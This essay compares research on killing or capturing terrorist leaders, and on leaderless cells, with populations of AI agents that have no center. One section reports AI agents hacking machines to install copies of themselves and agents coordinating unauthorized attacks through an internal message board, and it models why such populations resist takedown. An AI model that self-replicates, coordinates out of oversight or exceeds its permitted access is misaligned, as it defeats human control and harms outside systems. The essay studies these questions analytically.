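# Leadership decapitation and leaderless cells as analogies for AI populations without a center

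## What a leader does for a group, and what it means to have none

Leadership decapitation is the killing or capture of a group's top leader or leaders to weaken or end the group. Leaderless resistance is a doctrine under which individuals and small cells act on a shared ideology without orders from or contact with any headquarters, so that their enemies have no leader to find. Scholars of terrorism and insurgency have studied both, but only in groups of people. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can pursue a task over many steps, and large numbers of agents can run at once. A newer question is whether removing any one agent achieves anything when the population has no leader.

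Killing a leader harms a group only if it stops work that nobody else can take up. Freeman (2014), in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership (and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting)*, complains that the large statistical studies barely look at the leader himself, and asks what he does that no one else in the organization could do as well.

### The jobs of a leader

Freeman, who teaches at the US Naval Postgraduate School, divides a leader's work into inspiration and operational guidance. Inspiration addresses a collective action problem. Victory would benefit everyone on the group's side, but each fighter risks prison or death, so each sympathizer has a reason to let others do the fighting. A leader can overcome this through charisma, or through an ideology that defines the problem, the enemy, the remedy and the permitted means. Operational guidance includes setting strategy, choosing and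 timing attacks, and running the organization, including its recruitment, money, training and alliances.

These headings are too broad for a comparison with software, so it helps to separate six jobs: stating the goal, giving orders, passing information, allocating money and equipment, restraining members, and settling disputes. One person can do nearly all of them. Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Freeman concludes that to a large extent he was Aum. Asahara devised the cult's beliefs, chose the subway lines for the attack, set the penalties for disobedience, and was involved in nearly every fundraising scheme.

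More often, different people do these jobs. Jackson (2006), in *Groups, Networks, or Movements*, written at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, distinguishes strategic control over a group's aims, operational control over the activities that serve them, and tactical control over what members do from day to day. In the attacks of 11 September 2001, Osama bin Laden set the aims through his public statements, approved the operation and helped choose the targets. Mohammed Atta ran the cell that carried it out, although bin Laden tried to influence the timing. Directing members day to day usually takes a direct and continuing link, directing an overall plan may need only occasional meetings, and setting a goal may need no personal contact at all, as long as some mass medium carries the leader's words. When communications fail, Jackson writes, leaders lose tactical control first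 and strategic influence last. A group can therefore keep pursuing a goal after its chain of command has broken down.

Money and equipment can come from yet another source. Some analysts described bin Laden as a venture capitalist who funded attractive operations by other groups and left the tactics to them. The core of the Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in the Northern Ireland conflict, for a time controlled the group's units by controlling their weapons. Information can also spread without a commander. Supporters of the Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front, two banners under which activists sabotage property, used internet message boards to discuss possible targets and exchange manuals. Someone posting on such a board can influence what strangers do without having any authority over them.

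A leader's restraint on members is easier to notice when it fails. Under pressure from the security forces, the Provisional IRA gave its units more autonomy, which improved its own security and encouraged tactical innovation. Some units then made mistakes, attacked at bad moments or committed sectarian violence, and the leadership had to justify the results afterward. The leadership could still state the goal and speak for the organization, but it had lost part of its power to hold members back.

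Freeman does not list settling disputes as a separate function of a leader, but his Peruvian case implies it. By the time Abimael Guzmán, founder of the Maoist group Shining Path, was captured in 1992, he had left the choice of targets to regional commanders and kept control of the vision and strategy. From prison he called for peace talks, and the group split between supporters of a deal and a faction under his successor, Oscar Ramírez Durand, that kept fighting. Freeman reads the split as a sign that Ramírez could not inspire as Guzmán had. Nobody still at large had the standing to settle the dispute, either. But Guzmán's own change of course started it, so the case is not a clean test of how his absence harmed the group.

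As a group grows, its founder tends to give up some of his roles, because he can supervise only so many people. Freeman describes two ways this happens. A group may build a bureaucracy, as Hezbollah did in Lebanon with its council and specialized divisions, so authority stays central but no single official is critical. Or it may let cells make their own decisions. Inspiration can also stop depending on the leader's presence. Bin Laden's writings and videos allowed people who had never met a member of al-Qaeda to act on its behalf. On this theory, removing a leader can work only while he still provides inspiration or guidance, and even then it may fail. This may help explain why the tactic's record is so mixed.

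"Leader" is therefore too narrow a word for what an opponent might want to remove. A **center** is any element through which the other members get orders, information or resources, so that its loss affects them all. It can be a person, an office or a machine. A group is **headless** if it has no center that gives orders. A headless group may still have a **common dependency**, which is something all its members need, such as a host, a payment channel or access to a model, whether or not it commands them. A headless activist movement, for example, could still have a message board as its center for information. A **hub** is a member of a network with far more links than most others. Hubs often act as centers because so much passes through them, but they don't necessarily have authority over other members.

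### Four structures

A group's structure depends on how these jobs are divided among its members. Kilberg (2012), in *A Basic Model Explaining Terrorist Group Organizational Structure*, classified 246 of the most prolific groups active between 1970 and 2007 by whether they had a leader or leading council, at least one specialized department (such as a political wing or a bomb-making center), and a central executive that coordinated their actions. "Bureaucracies" had all three. "Hub-spoke" groups had a leader and specialized departments but no central executive, "all-channel" groups had only a leader, and "market" groups had none of the three.

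Kilberg's questions concern who decides. They leave out who knows whom, and a good deal of confusion about cells comes from running these together. A **cell** is a small unit whose members know little or nothing about the rest of the organization. With both matters in view, four structures need to be kept apart:

- In a *hierarchy*, orders run down from the top through known lines of authority. Hezbollah is Kilberg's example.
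- In a *hierarchy divided into cells*, orders still run down from the top, but members know only their immediate contacts.
- In a *network of linked peers*, members communicate directly and no superior directs them all. The nearest of Kilberg's types is the all-channel network, for which his example is the Abu Sayyaf Group, with cells of four or five people and a loosely coordinated leadership.
- *Unlinked cells* share only a goal. They have no central coordination and no explicit communication with one another, which is how Garfinkel, in *Leaderless resistance today*, defines leaderless resistance.

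A cell structure therefore often has a leadership. Kilberg opens with a scene from the film *The Battle of Algiers* in which a French colonel draws the organization of the FLN, the movement fighting for Algerian independence, as a pyramid on a blackboard. Each member knows only the person who recruited him and the person he recruited in turn, so a prisoner can betray very few people and the leaders are protected. According to Kilberg, the French worked out the structure by torture and reprisal, then destroyed the leadership. He adds that they would have had great difficulty if the cells had made their own decisions, which seems likely but is conjecture.

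Actual groups rarely fit one type for long. Kilberg finds market groups relatively rare, and he classes al-Qaeda as a hub-spoke network before September 2001 and an all-channel network after it. Jackson thinks the label also depends on where one draws the group's boundary. The people in direct contact with bin Laden formed a tightly controlled group, the affiliates he supported made a network, and everyone who acted on his statements belonged to a movement. Even the Earth Liberation Front, which both writers treat as a standard case of leaderless resistance, fails Garfinkel's strict test if its supporters trade advice on message boards. Under Jackson's looser definition, no one has tactical control, operational influence is weak at most, and opinion leaders shape the strategy. He also observes that a cell of several people will have its own authority structure, even if the movement has no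 leader.

A group's opponents also help determine its structure. Kilberg found looser forms more often in rich, free and long-established states, and he attributes this to stronger counterterrorism, which hierarchical groups struggle to survive. He measures counterterrorism by national income per head, a crude proxy, so the evidence for the pattern is stronger than the evidence for his explanation. The Provisional IRA's shift toward autonomous units is, however, consistent with that explanation.

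### AI agents, copies and botnets

The model inside an AI agent consists largely of weights, the numbers fixed by training, and one set of weights can run many times over. A **copy** is one running instance of a model, so a file of weights on a disk is not yet a copy. Copies share weights but can differ in instructions, memory and credentials, so they may be interchangeable in some respects and not in others. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as the deployment of a complete, working replica, which requires the application code and the runtime environment as well as the weights. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count the members of a population by active systems, not by machines or processes. New members need not be copies of old ones, since a population can also recruit systems that are already running. An orchestrator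 is an agent that divides work among other agents, checks it and combines the results. It and its subagents count as one member when they act as one system. As an example of scale, Crawley and Tanaka report that OpenAI recently set about 10,000 agents to work at the same time on one mathematical problem.

Conventional malware depends on a center that AI agents might not need. A botnet is a network of infected computers that an operator controls remotely, usually through command servers. Those servers are the botnet's center, and police can seize them. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) describes a similar seizure, in which Europol and its partners took 235 servers and 257 domains from three malware operations. One of them, CastleRAT, which lets an attacker control an infected computer remotely, lost 120 servers. An agent that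 carries its own goal may need no such server. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) showed that models could break into vulnerable test machines and install working copies of themselves, including weights, supporting software and prompt. They warn that an agent spreading in this way "cannot be contained at a single point".

A network can lack a central server and still have a leader. In the Sality botnet, which at its peak gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, infected computers communicated directly with one another. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that Europol regards such peer-to-peer botnets as harder to dismantle because they have no central point to shut down. Yet one operator still controlled Sality. On 31 August 2026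 investigators redirected the infected machines' traffic and disabled his command channel, and TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet* adds that authorities in several countries took its domain names. An agent that can work out its own next step from a stored goal might have no such operator, and cutting it off from whoever launched it would not by itself stop it.

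A group without a leader might still need many other things. Agents that run on stolen access to a company's model all depend on that company, whereas agents that have their own copies of the weights need computers, but not necessarily the same ones. Crawley and Tanaka cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents set up a message board inside the company's infrastructure, shared their discoveries of security flaws there and coordinated unauthorized attacks on outside systems. The board was a center for information, whether or not any agent gave orders through it, and the agents all depended on the infrastructure it ran on.

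Suppose, though, that a population has no center of any kind. Removing members could still matter through numbers alone, and Crawley and Tanaka offer a simple model of how. Let *N* be the number of agents, each of which tries independently to add more. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*, a success adds *κ* agents on average, and over the same interval the population loses a fraction *μ* of its members to shutdowns, detection or exhausted budgets. The expected change over one interval is then

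*N*(*κq* − *μ*).

Whether this is positive or negative does not depend on *N*. If one agent is removed, or half of them, the rest grow or shrink at the same proportional rate as before. If the agents instead make a joint attempt, the probability of success becomes *p*(*N*), which can rise with the size of the population, and the population shrinks whenever *p*(*N*) is less than *μ*/*κ*. There can then be a critical size below which the population declines and above which it grows. Removing enough agents, no matter which, would push a growing population below that size, but removing one would do so only if the population were barely above it.

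Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not offer it as a forecast. It assumes that a joint success adds agents in proportion to the existing population and that the rate of loss stays constant, although they acknowledge that a larger population might be easier to detect. It also averages over the members, so it cannot represent a hub whose loss would harm the group more than losing another member.

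## Does killing or capturing leaders weaken armed groups?

Freeman's theory implies that removing a leader will cripple some groups and barely affect others. Three researchers have tried to measure the usual effect. Jenna Jordan, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, concludes that leadership decapitation mostly fails. Bryan Price, a US Army officer who taught at West Point, found that it shortens the lives of terrorist groups, and Patrick Johnston, a political scientist at RAND, found that it helps governments win wars against insurgents. They studied many of the same groups, so much of the disagreement comes from what each compared and for how long.

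### Collapse within two years

In *When Heads Roll* (2009), Jordan counted an attack on a leader as a success only if the group was then inactive for two years, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. She also examined how often groups collapse when nobody removes their leaders, since some of those that lost a leader would have ended anyway. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that 70 percent of the groups that had not suffered decapitation collapsed, a higher rate than among groups whose leaders were attacked. Washington Monthly quotes her judgment that the marginal value of decapitation is negative for many groups, particularly larger, older, religious and separatist ones.

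This could mean that attacking leaders keeps groups alive, or it could mean that longer-lived groups are more likely to lose a leader. The police have far more chances to catch the leader of a group that fights for thirty years than the leader of one that falls apart in its second year. The groups that lost a leader would therefore include a disproportionate number of durable ones even if the loss made no difference. Raw collapse rates can't separate the two explanations. Jordan's case studies avoid this problem, though there are only three. Attacks on the leaders of the FARC, the Colombian guerrillas, did little to reduce its ability to inflict damage, while the Basque separatists of ETA and the Palestinian group Hamas carried out more or deadlier attacks afterward.

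Jordan returned to the question in *Leadership Decapitation* (2019), using 1,276 killings and arrests of terrorist leaders between 1970 and 2016, including senior figures below the top. This time she found no statistically significant effect on groups' survival in either direction. Overall, groups that lost leaders did not become less active or less lethal. However, removing the top leader was more likely to stop a group's activity than removing others near the top, and decapitation led to more activity by the most active groups. Islamist groups were 2.87 times as likely as others to renew their attacks within a year, a result that Miller highlights in a 2023 review, also titled *Leadership Decapitation*.

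Jordan bases her doubts on theory as well as these figures. She argues that bureaucracy, popular support and an ideology that doesn't depend on the leader can each help a group survive his loss. She also points out that confident predictions have often failed. In August 2016 an air strike killed Abu Muhammad al-Adnani, who was the Islamic State's spokesman and ran its operations outside Syria and Iraq. Analysts expected serious disruption, but in the following months the group still won recruits, held territory and carried out attacks. It was also losing ground in Iraq, but Jordan doubts that its leaders' deaths were the cause. She had already argued in *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* that Osama bin Laden's death was unlikely to cause a significant decline in al-Qaeda.

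The 1,276 cases are not independent tests, because many involve the same groups. In *No Silver Bullets*, the introduction to a roundtable of reviews, Tankel puts the number of groups at 180, and one of the reviewers, Megan Stewart, notes that most of the removals targeted nine of them. A group can keep adding failures to the record as long as it survives. Suppose nine groups each collapse after losing one leader, while a tenth survives thirty removals. Nine of the ten groups have ended, but only 9 of the 39 removals, or 23 percent, came before a collapse. Jordan's book covers 81 attacks on the leaders of Hamas and 288 on those of al-Qaeda and its affiliates. This repeated counting affects her results based on numbers of removals more than her comparisons of how long groups lasted.

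Stewart also wonders whether Jordan has cause and effect reversed. If governments target Islamist and separatist groups more often, those groups have more reason to guard their leaders and prepare successors. Their resilience might then come from being targeted and have little to do with ideology.

Jordan's measure of activity has a separate weakness. Craig Whiteside, an Islamic State specialist who contributed to the same roundtable, objects to her attack counts from the Global Terrorism Database, a large public record of attacks. The database lists 68 attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005, 5 in 2006 and 41 in 2007. Whiteside has collected 1,104 statements that the movement issued in 2006, more than 90 percent of which claim at least one attack. The group's founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, died in June 2006, so the database counts suggest that the group nearly stopped fighting in the year it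 lost him. In fact, the US military was close to ceding Anbar province to it that year. The error works against Jordan's thesis, and Whiteside thinks her conclusion is right.

### The whole life of a group

Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), objected to the two-year test, which he compared to rejecting chemotherapy because of its short-term side effects. He followed 207 groups active between 1970 and 2008 and recorded 204 occasions on which death or capture removed a leader from command. He included groups that had carried out at least four attacks, one of them fatal, or that a major state had put on a terrorism list. He measured a group's life from its first attack to its last, and considered the group to have ended if two years passed without another. Price preferred survival to attack counts because the counts are so incomplete. The Global Terrorism Database attributes 36 percent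 of its attacks to unknown groups.

By 2008, 93 of the 131 groups that had lost a leader had ended, or 71 percent, against 44 of the other 76, or 58 percent. This is the reverse of the pattern that Jordan reported in 2009, so the raw rates can't bear much weight on either side. Price's main results come from a Cox model, a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients survive under different treatments. It estimates the hazard, which is the rate at which groups that have lasted until time *t* then come to an end:

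*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …).

Here *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline hazard, each *x* is a fact about the group or its opponent, such as whether the group has lost its leader, and each *β* measures how strongly that fact raises or lowers the hazard. A **hazard ratio** is one group's risk of ending in a given period divided by that of a comparison group. For a yes-or-no fact, it equals exp(*β*). The method can include groups that were still fighting in 2008, even though their full lifespans were not yet known. It can also count a group as having a leader until the removal and as lacking one only afterward, which deals with the bias toward durable groups in a raw comparison.

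Price tried three assumptions about how long the loss of a leader affects a group: indefinitely, for two years, or only in the year it happens. Under all three, groups that had lost a leader were more likely to end, with hazard ratios from 3.6 to 6.7.

These ratios are less dramatic than they sound. Suppose a group with its leader in place has a 5 percent chance of ending in any one year, an invented figure that is not far from what Price's estimated average life of 16.2 years implies. A hazard ratio of 3.6 raises the chance to about 17 percent a year, or 31 percent over two years. A ratio of 6.7 raises it to about 29 percent a year, or 50 percent over two. With the lower ratio, more than two-thirds of the groups would still be fighting two years after losing their leaders. Price's data are similar, with only 40 of the 131 groups, or about 30 percent, ending within two years. Those 40 endings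 equal about a fifth of the 204 leader removals.

The effect also fades. When Price let it change over time, he obtained a hazard ratio of

exp(2.17 − 0.073*t*),

where *t* is in years. At *t* = 0 this is exp(2.17), or about 8.8. At *t* = 10 the exponent falls to 1.44 and the ratio to 4.2, and at *t* = 20 they are 0.71 and 2.0. The ratio halves every nine and a half years and reaches 1, which would mean no effect, only when *t* is about 30. Price nevertheless writes that at approximately twenty years decapitation may have no effect at all, presumably because the margin of error around the estimate includes 1 by then.

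Price's article is unclear about what *t* stands for. In the body, it is the group's age, so a group that loses its leader in its first year is 8.757 times as likely to end, and one that does so in its second year is 8.1 times as likely. A footnote instead treats *t* as the number of years since the decapitation. The difference is large for older groups. A group that loses its leader at the age of fifteen starts out about 2.9 times as likely to end if *t* is its age, but 8.8 times as likely, regardless of age, if *t* is the time since the loss. Price advises states to strike early and to consider spending less on hunting leaders as a group approaches its twentieth year, and only the first reading supports that advice. The first reading is also more natural, because a Cox model normally measures time from the start of the subject's life.

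Groups were also more likely to end when their leaders left in other ways. In the year of the change, the hazard ratio was 7.2 when the leader was killed or captured, 5.8 when the group expelled him, and 4.7 when he resigned. Price found no statistically significant difference between these figures. He infers that a state might hasten a group's end without killing anyone, for instance by exploiting its internal rifts. A less encouraging possibility is that groups tend to lose their leaders, by whatever means, when they are already in trouble.

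Price checked for this by looking at leaders who died of illness or in accidents, since such deaths should have little to do with how the group was faring. Groups that lost a leader this way were 2.5 times as likely to end as those that did not, though the result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). Price takes this as support for his main finding. Yet none of these groups ended in the year its leader died. He gives the number of cases as 16 in one place and 11 in another. If a natural death did as much damage as a capture, and the yearly baseline were again 5 percent, three or four groups out of eleven should have ended within the year. There are very few cases, and some groups had time to prepare because their leaders were ill for a long time. Even so, the gap suggests that part of the sevenfold effect may come from when governments manage to catch leaders.

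Price and Jordan also disagree about religious groups, which she considers especially hard to break. In his model, they were about 77 percent less likely to end than nationalist groups, but "almost five times" as likely to do so once they had lost a leader. The second figure may be the model's interaction term, the factor by which losing a leader matters more for religious groups than for nationalist ones. If so, it has to be multiplied by the 0.23 that remains after a 77 percent reduction. The result is a little over 1, so religious groups that lost leaders would be about as likely to end as nationalist groups that did. Price's raw counts don't suggest that religious groups are especially fragile either. Of the groups that lost leaders, 17 of 36 religious ones had ended, compared with 23 of 36 nationalist ones. Losing a leader may increase a religious group's chance of ending by a larger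 factor, but only because that chance was so low beforehand.

His later paper, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation Tactics Against Terrorist Groups*, also uses survival analysis and again finds that decapitation significantly raises the rate at which groups end.

### Comparing hits with misses

Selection bias makes it hard to tell whether removing leaders works, because the timing of government attempts isn't random. Governments may catch a leader because his group is already falling apart and its members have started to talk, which makes the tactic look more effective than it is. They may also strike because a growing group alarms them, and then the tactic looks less effective than it is. A bigger dataset doesn't remove this bias. Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), looked for a comparison that would avoid it.

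He compared campaigns in which an attempt to remove a leader succeeded with campaigns in which it failed. The state of the war influences whether a government tries to remove a leader, but luck strongly affects whether the attempt succeeds. Russian agents once hid explosives in a car that was due to take the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev to a conference in Moscow, but he survived because his itinerary changed and he went with another driver. If luck decides whether an attempt succeeds, the campaigns in which the leader escaped roughly show what would have happened in the others had the leader escaped there too.

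Johnston found 118 attempts (a table in the article lists 119) in 90 counterinsurgency campaigns from 1975 to 2003. Forty-six of them, or 39 percent, removed the leader. For the years that contained an attempt, he estimated

*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × SUCCESS + controls + error,

where *Y* is the outcome, such as whether the war ended that year, and SUCCESS is 1 if the government killed or captured the leader and 0 if he got away. The coefficient *β*₁ is then the difference between a hit and a miss. When an attempt succeeded, the war was 27 percentage points likelier to end in the same year, and the government was 32 points likelier to win it. Johnston's standard errors imply 95 percent ranges of about 12 to 43 points and 18 to 46 points. For comparison, a campaign in his data had about a 9 percent chance of ending in an average year, and the government had about a 5 percent chance of winning. It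 is odd that the figure for victory is the higher of the two, since a victory is one way for a war to end. Either settlements became slightly rarer or, given such wide ranges, the difference is noise.

Deaths and insurgent attacks also fell, but these results were statistically significant only in the versions of the analysis that controlled for region and type of attempt.

A gap between hits and misses could also arise because misses do harm. A botched raid may kill bystanders and bring the insurgents new recruits. To test this, Johnston matched years with attempts to similar years without any, and estimated the effects of success and failure separately. Success made the war about 28 percentage points more likely to end. Failure made it at most 3 points less likely to end, an effect he could not distinguish from zero. He admits that this second analysis is more speculative, because matching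 can only account for measured differences.

The comparison depends on the assumption that luck determined which attempts succeeded. Johnston checked whether successes and failures differed beforehand in the country's level of democracy, income, population and number of military personnel, or in the elevation of the fighting and its distance from the capital. Only population came close to a significant difference. But these variables describe the state and the terrain, not the insurgents' unity, their morale or how many of them were informing. Johnston observes that governments can get the intelligence they use to find a leader from his own followers. A crumbling group probably leaks more information, which makes its leader easier to catch when the group is already close to defeat. Raids and sweeps, which plausibly need the best intelligence, removed the leader 64 percent of the time, compared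 with 29 percent for bombs. Johnston controlled for the type of attempt, which accounts for that difference but not for differences in the quality of intelligence within each type.

It is also hard to separate cause from effect when the removal and the outcome fall in the same year. Johnston's list of successes includes Velupillai Prabhakaran, the leader of the Tamil Tigers, who died in 2009 as the Sri Lankan army overran the group's last territory. His death was as much a result of the defeat as a cause of it. The list also includes five leaders of Algeria's Armed Islamic Group removed between 1992 and 2002, so the group must have survived at least four of the removals counted as successes.

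### Where the disagreement lies

Jordan (2012) reviewed the two articles together in *Article Review 15*, praising the data and the statistics but disputing what they established. She questioned Price about the 70 percent of groups that had not ended within two years. If a group declines ten years after losing its leader, she argued, other things could well be responsible. This is a good objection to the version of his model in which the effect lasts forever. It is weaker against the versions that count only the year of the removal or the two years after it, because the hazard ratio was at least 3.6 in those as well.

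The length of the window therefore explains less of the dispute than Price suggests. The dispute depends more on whether one asks if a group ended or if it became more likely to end. A tactic can triple a group's small risk of ending and still fail most of the time. In that respect, the 40 groups out of 131 are compatible with both his optimism and her pessimism.

Jordan's later finding of no effect on survival is harder to reconcile with his. She counted lieutenants as well as top leaders, and both her results and common sense suggest that losing a lieutenant matters less. Her data also run to 2016, so they include many more years of American strikes on al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, which survived many losses. These differences might explain the contradiction. Running one researcher's method on the other's data would show whether they do.

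The studies also measure different outcomes. Price counts a group as alive if it carries out one attack every two years, so his results don't show when a group survives but is much weaker. He also counts a group that merges into a larger one as surviving for as long as the larger one does. Johnston measures whether a war ends, which can happen through a settlement that leaves the insurgents' organization intact. A group can also disappear while the violence continues. Colin Clarke, another of the roundtable's reviewers, warns that a leader's death may produce splinter groups more violent than the original, as he thinks happened with Mexican drug traffickers.

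Jordan's main objection to Johnston was that failed attempts are the wrong comparison for judging a policy. A government that misses once may well try again, so a group that survived one attempt could already have lost leaders in others. She wanted a comparison with groups that had never lost a leader. Johnston estimates how much a successful attempt helps a government that has already decided to target a leader, while Jordan asks whether governments that adopt the tactic do better than those that don't. Her question is more useful for policy, but her comparison reintroduces selection bias, since groups that have never lost a leader may be unusually well hidden or too harmless to target. Johnston's matched comparison with years without attempts partly answers her objection.

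She raised two further problems with his data. He looked only at top leaders, which could make the tactic seem more effective than it is, especially if the government had already done most of the damage by killing many of their deputies. His campaigns also stop in 2003, before many of the removals that failed to finish a group, although his list of successes includes five from 2004 to 2009.

The three studies disagree about whether decapitation works better against younger groups. Price and Jordan both find that it loses most of its effect after a group has existed for about twenty years. Johnston found the opposite tendency: successful decapitation raised the government's chance of victory by 46 percentage points in campaigns of more than ten years and by 28 points in shorter ones. But the 46-point figure comes from only 27 observations, and Jordan replied that dividing campaigns at ten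 years could not reveal a change at twenty. The studies also disagree about whether killing a leader works better than capturing him. In Johnston's data, killing raised the chance of victory by 37 points and capture by a statistically insignificant 7, while Price found no difference between the two.

Losing a leader probably makes a group that depends on him more likely to end soon, especially if the group is young, but most such groups survive for at least two years afterward. The size of the effect remains uncertain because neither Price nor Johnston could fully rule out that governments catch leaders when their groups are already failing.

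### Groups with no leader to count

All of these figures come from groups that had a leader to remove. Johnston started from a list of insurgent leaders, defined as the most powerful people in their organizations, and then searched news reports for attempts to kill or capture them. Price left out lone attackers such as Ted Kaczynski and Timothy McVeigh because he was studying organizations. He also required a fatal attack, which would exclude a movement that only destroys property, such as the Earth Liberation Front, unless a major state had put it on a terrorism list. Some attacks by leaderless cells may be among the 36 percent that the Global Terrorism Database can't attribute to any group.

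Price thought it was often impossible to verify how hierarchical a clandestine group is, so for the groups he included, he measured structure by whether they had one leader or several, a measure he called weak. Having one leader rather than several had no significant effect on a group's survival. This result provides almost no evidence about the effect of decentralization, because a group with two leaders can still be centralized.

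Commenting on other people's research, Johnston wrote that there was little empirical evidence that decentralized groups are more resilient. He thought it at least as plausible that they are less resilient, because small cells with little contact would struggle to organize large, sophisticated attacks. He did not test the claim directly. His closest test compared Islamist insurgencies, some of which have flat, cell-based structures, with other insurgencies. He found no significant difference, but he had only ten removals of Islamist leaders to study and warned against reading much into the result.

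In her reply, Jordan distinguished groups that break into cells because they have lost their leader from groups that were already highly decentralized, which his argument had not done. Groups that break up after the loss may well be weaker for it, but in her case studies the already decentralized groups coped better, though they still had a top leader to lose. Clarke goes further and says that decapitation "is not a viable tactic" against leaderless resistance. This is nearly true by definition, and he offers no figures for how such movements fare when the police arrest their members.

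Outsiders can also struggle to tell whether a group has a leader who matters. Before bin Laden's death in 2011, many analysts believed that al-Qaeda had become so decentralized that he no longer mattered much. Price points out that documents US forces took from his house showed he was still heavily involved in planning operations. A researcher who sorted groups by structure in 2010 might have misclassified al-Qaeda.

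Price's ratios compare groups that have lost a leader with groups that have not, so they are meaningless for a truly leaderless population, whether its members are people or AI agents. If his data had included such a movement, it would have been counted among the groups that had never lost a leader, as though its leader were alive and free.

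## Why some groups outlast their leaders, and how they behave afterwards

The averages cover very different outcomes, which a good account of decapitation has to explain. Aum Shinrikyo became a small, peaceful sect after the police arrested Shoko Asahara, while Algeria's Armed Islamic Group grew for years as it lost one leader after another.

### What makes a leader hard to replace

According to Price, the tactic works only if the leader matters to the group's success and **succession**, the replacement of a lost leader by someone able to do the same work, is difficult. A brilliant commander with an equally good deputy is therefore a poor target, as is an irreplaceable figurehead who contributes little to the group's success.

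Price thinks terrorist groups usually meet both conditions. He contrasts them with companies, where researchers have struggled to show that chief executives make much difference. Laws, markets, custom and a board constrain a chief executive, while the head of an underground group can change anything from its targets to its structure and answers to nobody unless a state sponsors him.

He says succession is difficult because these groups are violent, clandestine and based on values. Shared danger makes a violent group cohesive, and cohesive organizations are more likely to become unstable when their leader changes. The leader of such a group also has no legal authority to make people risk their lives, so he relies on charisma, which he can't simply pass on to a deputy.

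Secrecy makes succession harder. Written procedures would help a successor, but they would also help the police, so leaders avoid them. Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep this knowledge to themselves, because a deputy who knows how to run the group could take it over. Abu Nidal, who led a Palestinian group that bore his name, ordered the murder of 170 followers in one night because he suspected them of treachery. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path, prepared none of his lieutenants to command.

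Money attracts candidates to lead a drug cartel even when the job is likely to kill them, whereas a group held together by belief needs a leader who can explain the cause and persuade people to make sacrifices for it. After the arrest of Andreas Baader, a leader of the West German Red Army Faction, the next generation may have had better managers, but none gained as much control as the founders had.

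Price doesn't think any one of these traits is enough. Cartels are violent and clandestine, but they exist to make money. He cites a 2010 US Customs and Border Protection report, which found that removing important cartel figures had no effect on the drug trade. This comparison is of limited help, because the drug trade can survive the collapse of individual cartels. Cocaine kept flowing after Colombian forces killed Pablo Escobar in 1993, but that doesn't show that his Medellín cartel was resilient.

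His example of Aum has a similar problem. He reports that its membership fell by more than 90 percent in the 1990s and blames the loss of Asahara, who he says was the only person able to explain its complicated beliefs. But Freeman records that the police imprisoned the entire leadership along with Asahara and had detained 350 members by the end of 1995. Arrests on that scale would badly damage most organizations, even those whose founders were easy to replace.

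### What lets a group carry on

Jordan's theory explains how bureaucracy, popular support and ideology each help a group survive the loss of its leader. A bureaucratic group divides its work among departments and follows rules, so most of it can keep running while it has no leader. In The Cipher Brief's *Decapitation Not Effective Counterterrorism Policy*, she adds that the rules settle how to choose a successor. Popular support provides recruits, money and places to hide. If the group's ideology comes from a religious or national community, many other people can teach it.

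Hamas has all of these advantages. Jordan's 2011 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, *Can al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death*, describes a firm hierarchy at the top of the group and largely decentralized local networks below it. Hamas also earned support by providing education and social services. In 2004 Israel killed two of its top leaders, Ahmed Yassin and Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi. The killings disrupted Hamas for a while, but Jordan argues that they also made it more popular. Two years later, it won the Palestinian legislative elections. Election results have many causes, so the victory is better evidence that Hamas survived the killings than that they helped it.

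In the same article, Jordan reports that decapitation rarely worked against groups with more than 500 members, which she attributes to the bureaucracy that larger groups tend to develop. The Belfer Center's *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, Price's summary for policymakers, instead reports that large and small groups react similarly to losing a leader. Jordan also devised her theory to explain why small, young and ideological groups had proved easier to break, so that pattern can't serve as an independent test of the theory, and her case studies are better suited to testing it.

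Price thinks a group based on values depends heavily on its leader, while Jordan thinks a religious or separatist group can do without him. They seem to contradict each other, but they are mostly describing different groups. Aum's leader, Asahara, made up his own doctrine from pieces of Buddhism, Hinduism, Christianity and Nostradamus, so his followers had nowhere else to learn it. Freeman points out that Irish republicans in 1970 did not need an innovative thinker to persuade Catholics in Northern Ireland to resist British troops. The important difference is whether the leader invented the cause or inherited it, and "religious" is a poor label for that difference because Aum was religious too.

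Price's and Jordan's views on bureaucracy are closer than they appear. Price explains why clandestine groups avoid building a bureaucracy, and Jordan explains why groups that build one anyway are hard to destroy. Popular support probably helps determine which groups can maintain one, since offices and files are safer among people who won't inform on the group.

Freeman distinguishes inspirational from operational leadership to predict how losing a leader will harm a group. If the group loses the person who inspires it, members may no longer be willing to risk their lives, and rival visions may split the group or change its aims. If it loses the person who runs its operations, it should botch attacks, choose poor strategies, and have trouble with recruitment, money and alliances. Freeman expects the most damage where one person does both jobs, and the least where institutions have taken over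 both.

He tests this on the Armed Islamic Group, which had about eleven leaders in twelve years. The government or rivals killed at least eight of them. The group began as a loose collection of armed bands that shared a widespread Salafi ideology, a strict form of Sunni Islam, so its early leaders contributed little that others couldn't. It reached its peak strength of roughly 5,000 to 10,000 fighters in about 1996 or 1997, after losing at least four leaders. Its later leaders mattered more, particularly Djamel Zitouni, who made its ideology more extreme. Rivals killed Zitouni in July 1996, but by early 1997 his protégé Antar Zouabri was in charge and escalating the violence.

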